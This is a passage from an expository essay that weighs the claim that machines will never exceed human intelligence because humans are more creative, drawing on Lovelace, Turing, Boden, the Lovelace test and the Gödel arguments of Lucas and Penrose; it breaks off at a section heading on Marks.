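# The claim that robots will never exceed human intelligence because humans are more creative

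## What the claim says and why it rests on creativity

A popular argument about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) holds that robots will never exceed human intelligence because humans are more creative. People who make this argument usually grant that machines calculate faster and remember more than anyone can. But they believe that only people have creativity, the ability to come up with something new and worthwhile, and that this will always keep people ahead.

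Most people who make the claim today use "robot" loosely to mean AI software. In engineering, a robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world, using sensors, motors and software that connects them. An AI model is software that can control a robot but can also run in a data centre without a body, as the models behind chatbots do.

Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester, made the case in a Forbes column; the news aggregator PulseAugur gives its English title as "Here Is Something AI Can Never Do". His example is Atarashii Gakko!, a Japanese group of four performers in school uniforms who move between punk, hip-hop and jazz while dancing intricate choreography. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which relayed the column, Frank conceded that anyone could ask an AI for a video of such a band, but said a person would first have to think of so strange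 an idea. He doubted that the video would be half as stunning, and concluded that AI will never reproduce human creativity on its own.

Other writers describe the human advantage differently. *Why A.I. may never match human creativity* (Parameswara, 2026), an August commentary that hedges its claim with "may", distinguishes "smartness" from processing power, memory and pattern recognition. *Why AI Will Never Replace Human Creativity*, by Morgan, a brand executive at the software company Twilio, finds the human edge in the imperfection of the mind. The Entrepreneur column *Why Humans Still Matter in the Age of Intelligent Machines* says creativity includes caring about an idea enough to pursue it when nobody else understands it. David Galef's op-ed *Those who say AI will never match human creativity are wrong* (2025), listed under Montclair State University, takes the opposite view.

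"Replace", "match" and "reproduce on its own" mean different things, and none of them means "exceed in intelligence". Someone can deny that machines are creative and still expect them to be more intelligent than people. The Next Web's *AI is incredibly smart, but it will never match human creativity* (2019) takes this position, allowing that machine intelligence might already have surpassed the brain's intellectual power. Getting from "machines are not creative" to "machines will stay less intelligent than us" requires a further premise, which the popular version of the claim tends to leave unstated.

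### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs:

1. A machine that exceeded human intelligence would have to equal or outdo people at creative work.
2. No machine can ever be as creative as people are.
3. Therefore no machine will ever exceed human intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "creative" means the same thing in each, though the second condition is harder to meet.

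Whether creativity is required depends on what "exceed human intelligence" means. Intelligence is less like a single scale than a set of abilities, such as memory, arithmetic, planning, judging the mood of a room and using a screwdriver. Computers surpassed people long ago at some of these, and chess programs surpassed the grandmasters, but nobody concluded that a chess program is more intelligent than a person. The cognitive neuroscientist Tony Prescott observed in the mid-2010s that nobody agreed on how to tell when a machine had surpassed unaided human intelligence, though in *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind* he still thought it an interesting benchmark.

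If exceeding human intelligence means beating people at every ability, a permanent gap in creativity would be enough to make the claim true, almost by definition. But this would prove little, because a machine that outperformed every doctor, engineer and general but wrote dull poetry would still count as less intelligent than people. If it means getting better results overall, a defender of the claim has to show that speed, memory or many copies working at once could not make up for a shortfall in creativity. That is hard to show but not hopeless, since science, strategy and invention all seem to need new ideas.

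The other premise is that no machine can be as creative as people. To support it, defenders must identify a barrier that applies to every machine anyone could build, not just list what present systems do badly. They must also explain why the same barrier does not stop the human brain, which is a physical system too. Some defenders draw an explanation from theology or a theory of consciousness, but many newspaper columns make the claim without giving one.

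Some arguments for the same conclusion don't rely on creativity, so refuting the creativity argument would not refute them. Al Bayan's *What Machines Cannot Learn* (2026) summarises, in Arabic, an analysis by the computer scientist Peter Denning. He doubts that machines will reach human-level intelligence, because so much human skill is tacit. A professional violinist can play movingly without being able to explain everything that makes the playing work, and Denning thinks such knowledge depends on having a body and a life.

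### Two readings of "creative"

Creativity researchers mostly use what they call the standard definition: a product is creative if it is both original and effective for its purpose. Holyoak (2025), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, phrases this as "novel and useful". The definition excludes both a random string of letters, which is original but useless, and a correct copy of a known proof, which is effective but unoriginal. What counts as effective depends on the product, so a bridge has to stand and a joke has to be funny.

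The definition applies to the product, not the maker, so a machine's poem or proof can satisfy it. Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist and poet who thinks human creativity is different in kind, accepts that many accomplishments of current AI have at least an initial claim to being called creative. Anyone who wants to reject that claim in principle has to add a condition about where the product came from. Holyoak adds autonomy, meaning that the creator chooses its own goals and judges its own drafts, and authenticity, meaning that the work expresses an individual consciousness. He reports that he and some other theorists go further and hold that emotion and subjective experience can never exist in a non-biological computer.

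The popular claim has two readings. The performance reading is that people will always produce better creative work than machines. The authorship reading is that a machine is not truly creative, whatever it produces. Frank's column contains both. He doubts that an AI video would be half as stunning, which concerns performance, and he says a human must supply the strange idea, which concerns authorship.

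*AI can't function without our creativity*, McDiarmid's op-ed for the Chicago Tribune, is a pure case of the authorship reading. McDiarmid, a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, follows the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who held that creation comes from freedom and makes something out of nothing, while the world of necessity only rearranges what already exists. McDiarmid argues that AI belongs to necessity because it depends on human code, data and prompts. He can call its output remarkable because no output could count against his view. However, one of his own examples of everyday human creativity is a reorganised room, which is clearly rearrangement. The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly argues along similar lines in MIT Technology Review, classing machine-made Bach chorales as mimicry even though they fool experts.

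The premises of the three-step argument are most plausible on different readings of "creative". It is believable that a superior machine would have to do creative work well if the word refers to results. The claim that no machine can ever be creative is easiest to defend if it refers to an inner source. On those readings, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A machine that was no true author could still write the better novel or find the better drug, just as a chess engine beats its opponent whether or not it understands the game.

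A defender can try to close the gap by arguing that the inner source shows in the work. Holyoak tried to show this with a poem he wrote over three and a half months, drawing on a television drama, the loss of his house to fire and the memory of his newborn son's gaze. He then gave the line that had inspired him to GPT-5, the language model behind ChatGPT in 2025, and it produced a poem in seconds. Two expert poets compared the poems without knowing which was which. Both found a nuanced perspective in the human poem and bland platitudes in the machine's. The argument needs this sort of evidence, but the study covers only one poem by one poet, who also designed the comparison, and one poem from one model. It also doesn't show whether the difference in quality came from the model's missing life experience or from a weakness that a later model may not have.

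### How a language model produces text

Many statements of the claim rest on a description of the software that is often wrong in important ways. McDiarmid describes AI as working letter by letter through "if-then protocols". A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and nobody writes its rules by hand. Developers train a large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Usually they then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. After that, the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability are no longer simply the ones most common in human writing.

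To produce text, the model reads everything so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

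A program continuing the phrase "The moon is a" might, at temperature 1, pick "rock" 70 percent of the time, "lamp" 20 percent and "wound" 10 percent. At temperature 0.5, these probabilities become about 91, 7 and 2 percent. At temperature 2, they become about 52, 28 and 20 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "rock" approaches 100 percent.

Persuasion's essay *Why AI Will Never Rival Human Creativity* argues that AI picks the most likely next word, while artists make unlikely choices that look like mistakes. This describes the software accurately only near temperature zero. At ordinary settings, models often produce unlikely words. The essayist could fairly reply that randomness is not art, and that a higher temperature makes every word less predictable, including those that should stay the same, whereas a good writer puts an unusual word where it fits. But the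 model recalculates its probabilities from the whole preceding text, so a word that is rare in general can be likely in a particular poem. A better question is whether models can find words that are both surprising and fitting. The engineer David Cropley has argued that the tension between these two qualities sets a mathematical ceiling on models' creativity.

### More creative than whom, and for how long

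"Humans are more creative" could refer to the average person, the best people in a field, or humanity as a whole, including people not yet born. A machine might outperform the average person at some task but stay far below the best. It might also outperform any individual but produce less variety than eight billion people with different lives. Freethink's *The artifact isn't the art* reports a related distinction from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, between creativity that transforms a domain and personal creativity that may matter only to the person who has it. Most people never transform a domain, so if creativity requires that, very few humans are creative.

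Defenders of the claim often switch between standards of comparison. In *The Human Edge*, the economist Pablo Peña (2025) imagines training a language model on everything recorded up to 1939, before John Lennon and Paul McCartney were conceived, and asking it for songs that match what critics later wrote about the Beatles. He says it would not produce "Yesterday", because nothing in the data could reveal the lives that inspired the song and because the critics' adjectives fit countless other songs. He is surely right, but no songwriter alive in 1939 could have produced "Yesterday" either. The example shows that nobody can predict a particular future work. It leaves open whether the model could write a different song just as good. Peña does establish the narrower point that a model trained on the past is no substitute for all the people still to come, which compares one machine with humanity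 as a whole. He also grants that talk of language models may look naive to readers who expect AI to start improving itself.

Some writers instead compare AI alone with people who use AI. Prescott predicted that humans with AI would beat AI alone, as human-computer teams did in chess when he wrote. Techdirt's editor says in *How To Think About AI* (2026) that when AI works well, a human is providing the knowledge and the creativity. That may be true, but the original claim was about people against machines, and a team's win is weak evidence that its human member is the more creative one.

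"Never" covers every future machine, so a defect in language models cannot establish the claim unless all later machines must share that defect. "Always" means that people are more creative now and at every later date, so a single period in which machines do better creative work would refute it. Both words are easier to defend on the authorship reading, because no result, however good, would count as the machine's own creation. But on that reading, the claim no longer predicts what machines will be able to do.

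### How creativity became the chosen advantage

The claim rests on creativity partly because it was what remained after people conceded other abilities to machines. Ajay Kumar Sood, principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, said bluntly in remarks reported in The New Indian Express' *Outsourcing creativity to AI will lead to decline of humanity* (2026) that people cannot outwork a horse and that "our creativity and higher order thinking are all we have". In 2019, The Next Web's essayist likewise conceded storage, parallel computation and speed to machines before naming consciousness and creative thinking as humanity's "safe-haven". Elimination is a reasonable way to identify an ability machines had not yet matched, but it gives no reason to think they never will. Other people start from an older religious idea, which Berdyaev expressed in 1916, that creativeness is the deepest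 mark of the human person, so they do not choose creativity by elimination.

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated how exposed 702 occupations were to machine learning and advanced robotics, and produced the widely repeated figure of 47 percent of jobs. The two Oxford researchers used data on features such as finger dexterity and persuasion, which affect how easily a machine could do a job. Their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* name three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, social intelligence, and creativity. They expected humans to remain useful for their creativity and social intelligence.

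In a passage reproduced in Ross Dawson's *As more jobs are automated*, however, Frey and Osborne expected a first wave of automation, then a slowdown, then a second wave that would depend on "overcoming the engineering bottlenecks related to creative and social intelligence". They were describing a delay of unknown length, so the 2013 paper does not support the claim that robots will never exceed human intelligence.

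Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) recalled that they had firmly believed in the creativity bottleneck "in the absence of major unforeseen leaps". They still held much of this belief. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), they argued that AI does best where people know what to optimise for, such as the score in a video game. But if the goal is something entirely new, they asked, "for what do you optimize?" Frey told the magazine that the technology suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

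The question has more force in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a program can check a proof that nobody has seen before, so the goal can be exact even when the solution is unknown. No comparable check exists for a novel, but novelists don't have a formula to optimise either. They rely on taste, and how much of that a model can learn from human judgements needs to be tested.

Bakhshi, who worked with Frey and Osborne on the creative economy, seems to have moved further from the view that creative work resists automation. The title of *Creativity vs. Robots* (Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, 2015) opposes the two. After ChatGPT's release, Bakhshi, Siepel and Wang wrote in *What UK Job Postings Reveal About the Changing Demand for Creativity Skills* that generative AI already showed considerable potential to automate creative tasks. The abstract of *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026) likewise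 describes that view as a long-held assumption now under challenge.

All of this research concerns jobs, which are weak evidence for or against the claim. A creative job can survive even if a machine would have better ideas, because clients want a person to talk to or hold responsible. Wages may be better evidence than job counts. The Oxford Internet Institute, summarising the reappraisal, says that creative jobs are less prone to automation but that creative professionals might face more competition and lower pay as AI makes content easier to produce.

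## The argument that machines only follow instructions or recombine old material

The idea that a machine can do only what people order it to do goes back to Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, which appeared in English in 1843. The Analytical Engine was a general-purpose mechanical calculator, controlled by punched cards, that Babbage designed but never completed. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, wrote the article, and the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated it and added notes longer than the article. In Note G she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

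Lovelace was warning against hype. She opened the note by observing that people tend to overrate a new subject and then, once it disappoints them, to undervalue it. In other notes she expected a lot from the engine. She thought it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on. She also thought it could solve problems that nobody had worked out, if people knew which operations to put on the cards. People could even invent mathematical laws at random and have the engine produce results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she expected little more than amusement from that.

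Lovelace denied that the engine could anticipate mathematical truths by itself, but she did not deny that it could produce something new. She was also describing one design. Later versions of her argument are broader. *Creativity in AI*, a 2024 survey of research on the subject, attributes to her a statement about "computers" and "programs". The wording reads like a modern paraphrase, and it turns her remark about one engine into a rule for all machines.

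### Turing's replies

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called this argument "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and answered it in several ways. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe that machines could think for themselves, but this didn't show that they can't. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, then an Analytical Engine with enough storage and speed could have done so too.

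Turing also responded to the objection that a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked who could be certain that their own original work did not come from what they had been taught or from following well-known general principles. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to explain what human originality involves besides teaching and such principles, though Turing's question doesn't show that machines can create anything.

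Turing preferred to discuss the objection that machines never "take us by surprise", because he could answer it from experience. He reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. This is probably his weakest reply, since things that aren't creative, such as a burst pipe, can surprise us too. Even a simple program can be unpredictable without being creative. Turing had written a small one that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones.

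Turing expected critics to object that his surprise at a machine's results came from a "creative mental act" on his part and did the machine no credit. He answered that people need the same mental act to find anything surprising, whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine, so the objection would deny credit to human authors as well. He also attributed the objection to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out consequences would have no merit, and most of mathematics would be worthless.

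Turing's best reply concerns machines that learn. He suggested that engineers could program something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The basic learning procedure would stay fixed while the machine acquired and dropped more temporary rules. Turing compared this arrangement to the United States Constitution. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the British philosopher Margaret Boden gives the early example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat him in the 1950s. She also points out that if programmers could tell a computer explicitly what to do, there would be no bugs.

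A defender can reply that Samuel wrote the learning procedure, so the program's victories trace back to him. The engineer Robert J. Marks makes this argument in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*. He admits that programs' answers sometimes surprise him but insists that "they always result from their programming". This is true in the sense that every output has causes in the program, its data and any random numbers it uses. But that doesn't mean the programmer had the idea. A student's proof may result from good teaching, but we don't credit the teacher with a proof the teacher never found.

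### The modern version: remixing

Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, so critics now tend to point to its data. They argue that the model learned everything from people's work and can only rearrange it. On this view, any creativity in the output belongs to the millions of writers and artists who produced that work, just as Lovelace gave the credit to whoever prepared the cards.

Some people who make this argument mean that models copy their training text. *Creativity in AI* reports that language models occasionally reproduce large amounts of it. Those passages aren't original, but occasional copying doesn't show that the rest of a model's output is copied too.

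More often, critics mean that even a new output consists of old parts. That is true of almost everything, including every novel written in existing English words. The description also leaves out later training, which rewards the model for good answers that it produces itself and that need not match anything in its data. To show that machines will always stay behind humans, a critic who makes the remixing argument has to identify some kind of novelty that rearrangement cannot produce.

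### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden's definition of creativity is close to the standard one, but she counts an idea as novel if it is new to whoever had it, even if someone else had it first. She distinguishes three ways of arriving at such ideas.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Boden's human example is Macbeth's description of sleep as something that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". Her machine example is JAPE, a 1990s program that composed punning riddles, such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." JAPE searched a network of more than 30,000 units for words whose meanings, sounds and spellings fitted one of its joke patterns.

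Boden thought combining ideas was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer, though people who dismiss AI as remixing usually assume it is the easy part. A program can pair stored concepts endlessly, but picking the apt pairs takes a huge amount of background knowledge. Understanding why the Macbeth line works requires knowing that people mend torn sleeves by knitting and that sleep relieves a worried mind. No AI system in 2009 had such knowledge on a human scale, and Boden said that matching people at this would be extremely difficult but possible in principle. Language models have since picked up a great deal of this knowledge from text, which has removed some of the difficulty she described.

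Exploratory creativity means searching within a set of rules, such as a style of painting or a theory of molecules, for things nobody has found. Boden thinks Mozart spent most of his time doing this. Her machine example is AARON, a drawing and painting program that the artist Harold Cohen began developing in the late 1960s. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and admitted that he would not have had the courage to use some of its colour schemes. AlphaGo's move 37 also stayed within the rules of its game, yet it startled Go professionals in 2016.

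Transformational creativity changes the rules of a conceptual space, making previously impossible ideas possible. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were basically strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a new area of chemistry. Boden's machine example is a genetic algorithm, a procedure that makes random changes to a design, keeps the best versions and repeats. A team at the University of Sussex used one to evolve electronic circuits that would oscillate. They were amazed to get a primitive radio receiver, which picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended partly on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in.

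### Whether machines can change the rules

Transformation is the kind of creativity that critics say machines lack. One of their targets was BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the original scientists' data. BACON's programmers had told it to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Critics argued that the great achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature followed mathematical patterns at all. Boden accepts much of this criticism, saying that the programs found answers to questions people had "spoon-fed" them.

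The theorists Howard Pattee and Peter Cariani granted that a program might vary its behaviour without limit, but held that it could never become sensitive to something its designers had left out. In their view, no artificial eye could evolve unless the programmer had allowed for light. Boden answers with the Sussex circuit, which acquired a sensor that nobody had planned, though she concedes that this was an accident that researchers might be unable to repeat on purpose. The circuit was also a physical object exposed to radio waves, so it is a counterexample to the claim that no machine can acquire an unplanned sense, but it is not evidence about software that only processes text.

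Critics face a further difficulty because Boden finds no sharp line between exploring a space and changing it. Any change to the rules, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was fundamental. Changing the rules can even be too easy. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program nested whole image-making programs inside one another. Its images were so unlike their predecessors that it could not keep up a style, which frustrated people who wanted to develop one. Changing the rules in a way that others come to value is difficult, and human innovators often fail at that too, at least in their lifetimes.

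Boden rejected the performance claim, concluding that AI can model all three kinds of creativity and that a computer could produce apparently creative work. She had some sympathy with the authorship claim. In *Computer models of creativity*, Boden (2000) imagined a reader protesting that computers can't really be creative, and replied, "For the record, I agree with you", though perhaps for different reasons. In 2009 she wrote that whether computers are really creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer, because it depends on disputes about meaning, consciousness and who belongs to the moral community.

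### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test. They were dissatisfied with the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's, because it encourages programmers to build systems that trick people. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions of their alternative. A system passes if and only if:

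1. it produces an output;
2. it does so through processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke such as a hardware error;
3. its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The blogger tra38, in *The Lovelace Test Responds*, quotes an example that motivates the second condition. A factory robot wrongly attaches a spare tyre to a bumper, and some designers see the result as the beginnings of a new kind of car, but nobody would say the robot originated the car.

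The third condition is more problematic because it depends on what the designer knows. Suppose two laboratories build the same program, and it writes the same poem in both. One laboratory has kept records and can trace how the poem came about, while the other has lost its notes. The program would fail the test in the first laboratory and might pass it in the second, although it did the same thing in both. The condition would also give odd results for people. If neuroscientists could explain how Shakespeare's brain produced the line about sleep, the line would fail the condition even though it would be no less creative.

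Riedl reports a related criticism, that the test is unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build a system could, given enough time, explain its output, including which data led to it if the system learns. Present-day models make this problem worse because the result depends on how much explanation the test requires. Their developers can explain in general how a model generates text, but usually cannot trace a particular sentence through the model's billions of numbers. Every model therefore fails if a general explanation is enough, but even a dull limerick can pass if the test requires a complete trace.

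The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) words the test more strictly, requiring the explanation to appeal to the system's architecture, knowledge base and core functions, but this doesn't settle how detailed the explanation must be. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article on whether any program has met the conditions for passing, stresses that surprising results do not equate to creativity. For Marks, what matters is whether the programmer can explain the result in hindsight.

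Riedl's replacement test leaves out the designer. A human judge asks for a type of work that meets certain requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects any requirements that would be unrealistic for an average person to meet. The judge keeps adding requirements until the system fails, and the system's score is the average number of rounds it passes across many judges. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no story generator could pass. Chatbots now routinely write stories that meet such requirements, but the test demands only amateur quality, so this doesn't show that they write as well as good novelists.

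### People recombine too

The usual reply to the remixing argument is that people also work with what they have learned. Shakespeare borrowed many of his plots, and when he linked sleep with knitting in Macbeth, he was combining what Boden calls "two boringly familiar ideas". Rings were a familiar shape before Kekulé proposed one as the structure of benzene. If using old material makes a work uncreative, most of the human examples are uncreative too.

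Defenders can accept this and still point to two differences. The first is that people choose their own goals, whereas BACON's programmers chose its questions and a user usually chooses a chatbot's task. This is a serious objection, because finding the right question can matter more than answering it. But it concerns who sets the task, not recombination, and people often do original work on tasks that others set. Later programs in the BACON family also proposed new experiments. A defender may reply that their programmers made them do so, but then has to explain why goals shaped by evolution and upbringing still count as our own.

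The second difference is that people can learn directly from the world, while a language model learns from records of it. A model trained on the medical books of 1840 could hardly have established that handwashing prevents childbed fever, as Ignaz Semmelweis did later that decade, because the evidence was in the hospital wards and not in the books. This limit applies to a system that has only old text, but not to one that is given the hospital's death records, or is connected to instruments and allowed to run experiments. Because the limit depends on how a machine is built and used, it cannot support a claim about all machines.

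If the claim is about performance, Lovelace's objection gives no reason to expect a permanent human lead, since Samuel's checkers program followed his instructions and still beat him. The remixing argument supports a more modest prediction, that machines will be weakest at asking new questions and at changing the rules in ways people value. This may well be true of current systems, and proofs and discoveries made by machines can provide evidence for or against it.

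The argument is more convincing as a claim about authorship. When a person has the idea, writes the prompt and picks the best of twenty results, that person can reasonably get much of the credit, and the people whose work trained the model may deserve some too. To claim that no machine could ever earn any credit, a defender needs a stronger premise, such as Berdyaev's view that true creation comes from nothing. But anyone who accepts that premise and thinks human ideas have causes, in brains, teachers and books, would also have to deny that people create anything.

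## The argument that creativity cannot be computed

Some defenders of the claim have used mathematical logic to argue that machines have a limit no redesign could remove. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds are not computers, because people can recognise such truths and computers can't. The engineer Robert J. Marks makes the related claim that creativity cannot be computed.

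### Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can check a proof in such a system step by step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including 2 + 2 = 5.

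Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that, for every consistent formal system that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, there is a true sentence the system cannot prove.

Gödel found this sentence by giving every formula and every proof a number. The claim that a list of formulas proves a particular formula then becomes a claim about two numbers, which the system can express. He could then construct the sentence, usually called G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is all G means, G is true.

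This reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove that conditional statement too. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the first theorem to the conclusion that no machine can do everything a human mind can:

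1. A machine has a definite, finite set of basic operations and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a sentence G that it cannot prove, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
3. A person looking at the system from outside can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
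4. So for every machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
5. Therefore no machine is a complete model of the mind.

One response is to add G to the machine's axioms, but Lucas pointed out that this creates a different machine with its own unprovable sentence. The same happens if engineers give the machine a rule for adding such sentences forever. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that it would have to choose the statements either by rule, in which case Gödel's method applies again, or at random, in which case it would not look very intelligent.

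Turing had replied to an argument of this kind eleven years earlier. His own theorem shows that for any computer that answers yes-or-no questions, there are questions about the behaviour of some machine that the computer will either get wrong or never answer. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people give too many wrong answers to feel very superior, and that a person who catches out one machine has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once.

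Lucas had a good answer to the last point. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine, so finding one failure in each candidate is enough to refute them. But this does not show that people are free of such limits. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought the argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives an example named after Whiteley: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert this sentence, but that does not make their minds different in kind from his.

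### Knowing that the system is consistent

The third step of Lucas's argument is the weakest. A person can see that G is true only after establishing that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a system that captured everything a human mathematician could prove might be far more complicated. People have wrongly believed simpler systems to be consistent, including Gottlob Frege's formal theory of sets.

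No algorithm can determine for every formal system whether it is consistent. If people could always tell whether a system is consistent, they would have an ability that computers lack, but this is what Lucas set out to prove, so he cannot assume it. Without that ability, a person looking at a sufficiently complicated machine knows only that its Gödel sentence, G, is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too.

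The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem would then not apply to them, since an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including its own G. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction withdraw one of the statements. He also argued that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all. In his view, they may support this assumption with informal arguments, because Gödel ruled out only a formal proof within the system.

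People do care about contradiction, as Lucas said. But having to assume something does not make it true, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a person's beliefs could contain a contradiction that never comes to light. Programs can also retract mistakes. Lucas said that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still fall under Gödel's theorem, but to find a true sentence that the machine could not prove, somebody would again have to know that its corrected output was consistent.

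Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, questions what Lucas means by "prove". He imagines a machine called Maud. Maud cannot derive its own G from its axioms, but neither can Lucas, because no such derivation exists. Lucas can argue informally that G is true, but nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents Maud from giving the same argument, and today's chatbots can give it on request.

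Benacerraf also rebuilt Lucas's argument in a stricter form to see what it would prove. He found that the following statements about a person and a machine cannot all be true:

- The person can prove that the machine's system is strong enough for arithmetic.
- The person can prove that everything the machine proves is something the person can prove too.
- The machine can prove everything that follows from what the person can prove.

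Lucas rejects the last of these, but a critic can reject one of the others. People may be machines whose programs are too complicated for them ever to identify. Benacerraf joked that such a machine could not obey Socrates' command to know itself. Lucas responded that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the relevant sentence. Their help would make long calculations easier, but it would not assure him that the system was consistent. According to the abstract of his 1968 reply, listed on PhilArchive, he accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument cannot be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises.

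In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Lucas thinks Gödel believed the first alternative, but the theorem does not show which is true.

### Penrose's version

Penrose defended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In a reply to critics of the second book, Penrose (1996) said the argument concerned what mathematicians as a community could prove in principle, not any individual's abilities. He concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truths. A sound algorithm proves only true statements. If mathematicians knew that theirs was sound, they would also know that its sentence G was true, even though the algorithm could not prove G.

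Someone who believes that the mind is a computer can accept this conclusion and say that mathematicians use an algorithm they cannot recognise as sound. Penrose admits that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. Advanced mathematics did not help our remote ancestors survive, so he doubts that natural selection would have produced such a sophisticated algorithm for it. He thinks it more likely that evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which no computer has. But evolution could equally have favoured a general ability to learn that runs on an algorithm, and people could later have applied it to mathematics.

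*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting than the first. Suppose that a mathematician's methods of proof together amount to a formal system F. She trusts her methods, so under this assumption she concludes that F is sound. She then considers F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F, and concludes that F′ is sound too. The Gödel sentence of F′ must then be true, but F′ cannot prove it. Yet F′ should be able to prove it, because she deduced it using only her own methods and the assumption that she is F. This is a contradiction, so her methods cannot amount to any formal system.

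This version is cleverer because the mathematician relies on confidence in her own methods and does not have to inspect F for contradictions. Chalmers objected that claiming to know one's own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a computer. If he is right, the contradiction in Penrose's argument might come from that claim, and the mathematician could still be F. Penrose replied that the problem disappears if the argument covers only statements of the form "this computation will never stop."

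Even with this restriction, the argument works only if the mathematician is right to trust her methods. Drew McDermott, another critic, cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which was accepted for eleven years before anyone found the mistake. Penrose answered that such errors can be corrected and that he was describing an ideal mathematicians try to reach. That is a fair description of mathematics, but people can work towards an ideal without reaching it, and perhaps computers can too.

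Penrose also replied to people who expect AI to succeed by training systems that nobody fully understands. He argued that even if nobody can understand the finished program, its makers know the procedures that produced it and could work out the corresponding formal system from those. However, knowing how a model was trained does not show that all its mathematical claims are true. Penrose argued separately that allowing for errors does not defeat his argument, but his argument still depends on an ideal of error-free mathematics that no present model or person meets.

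### Marks on creativity and superintelligence

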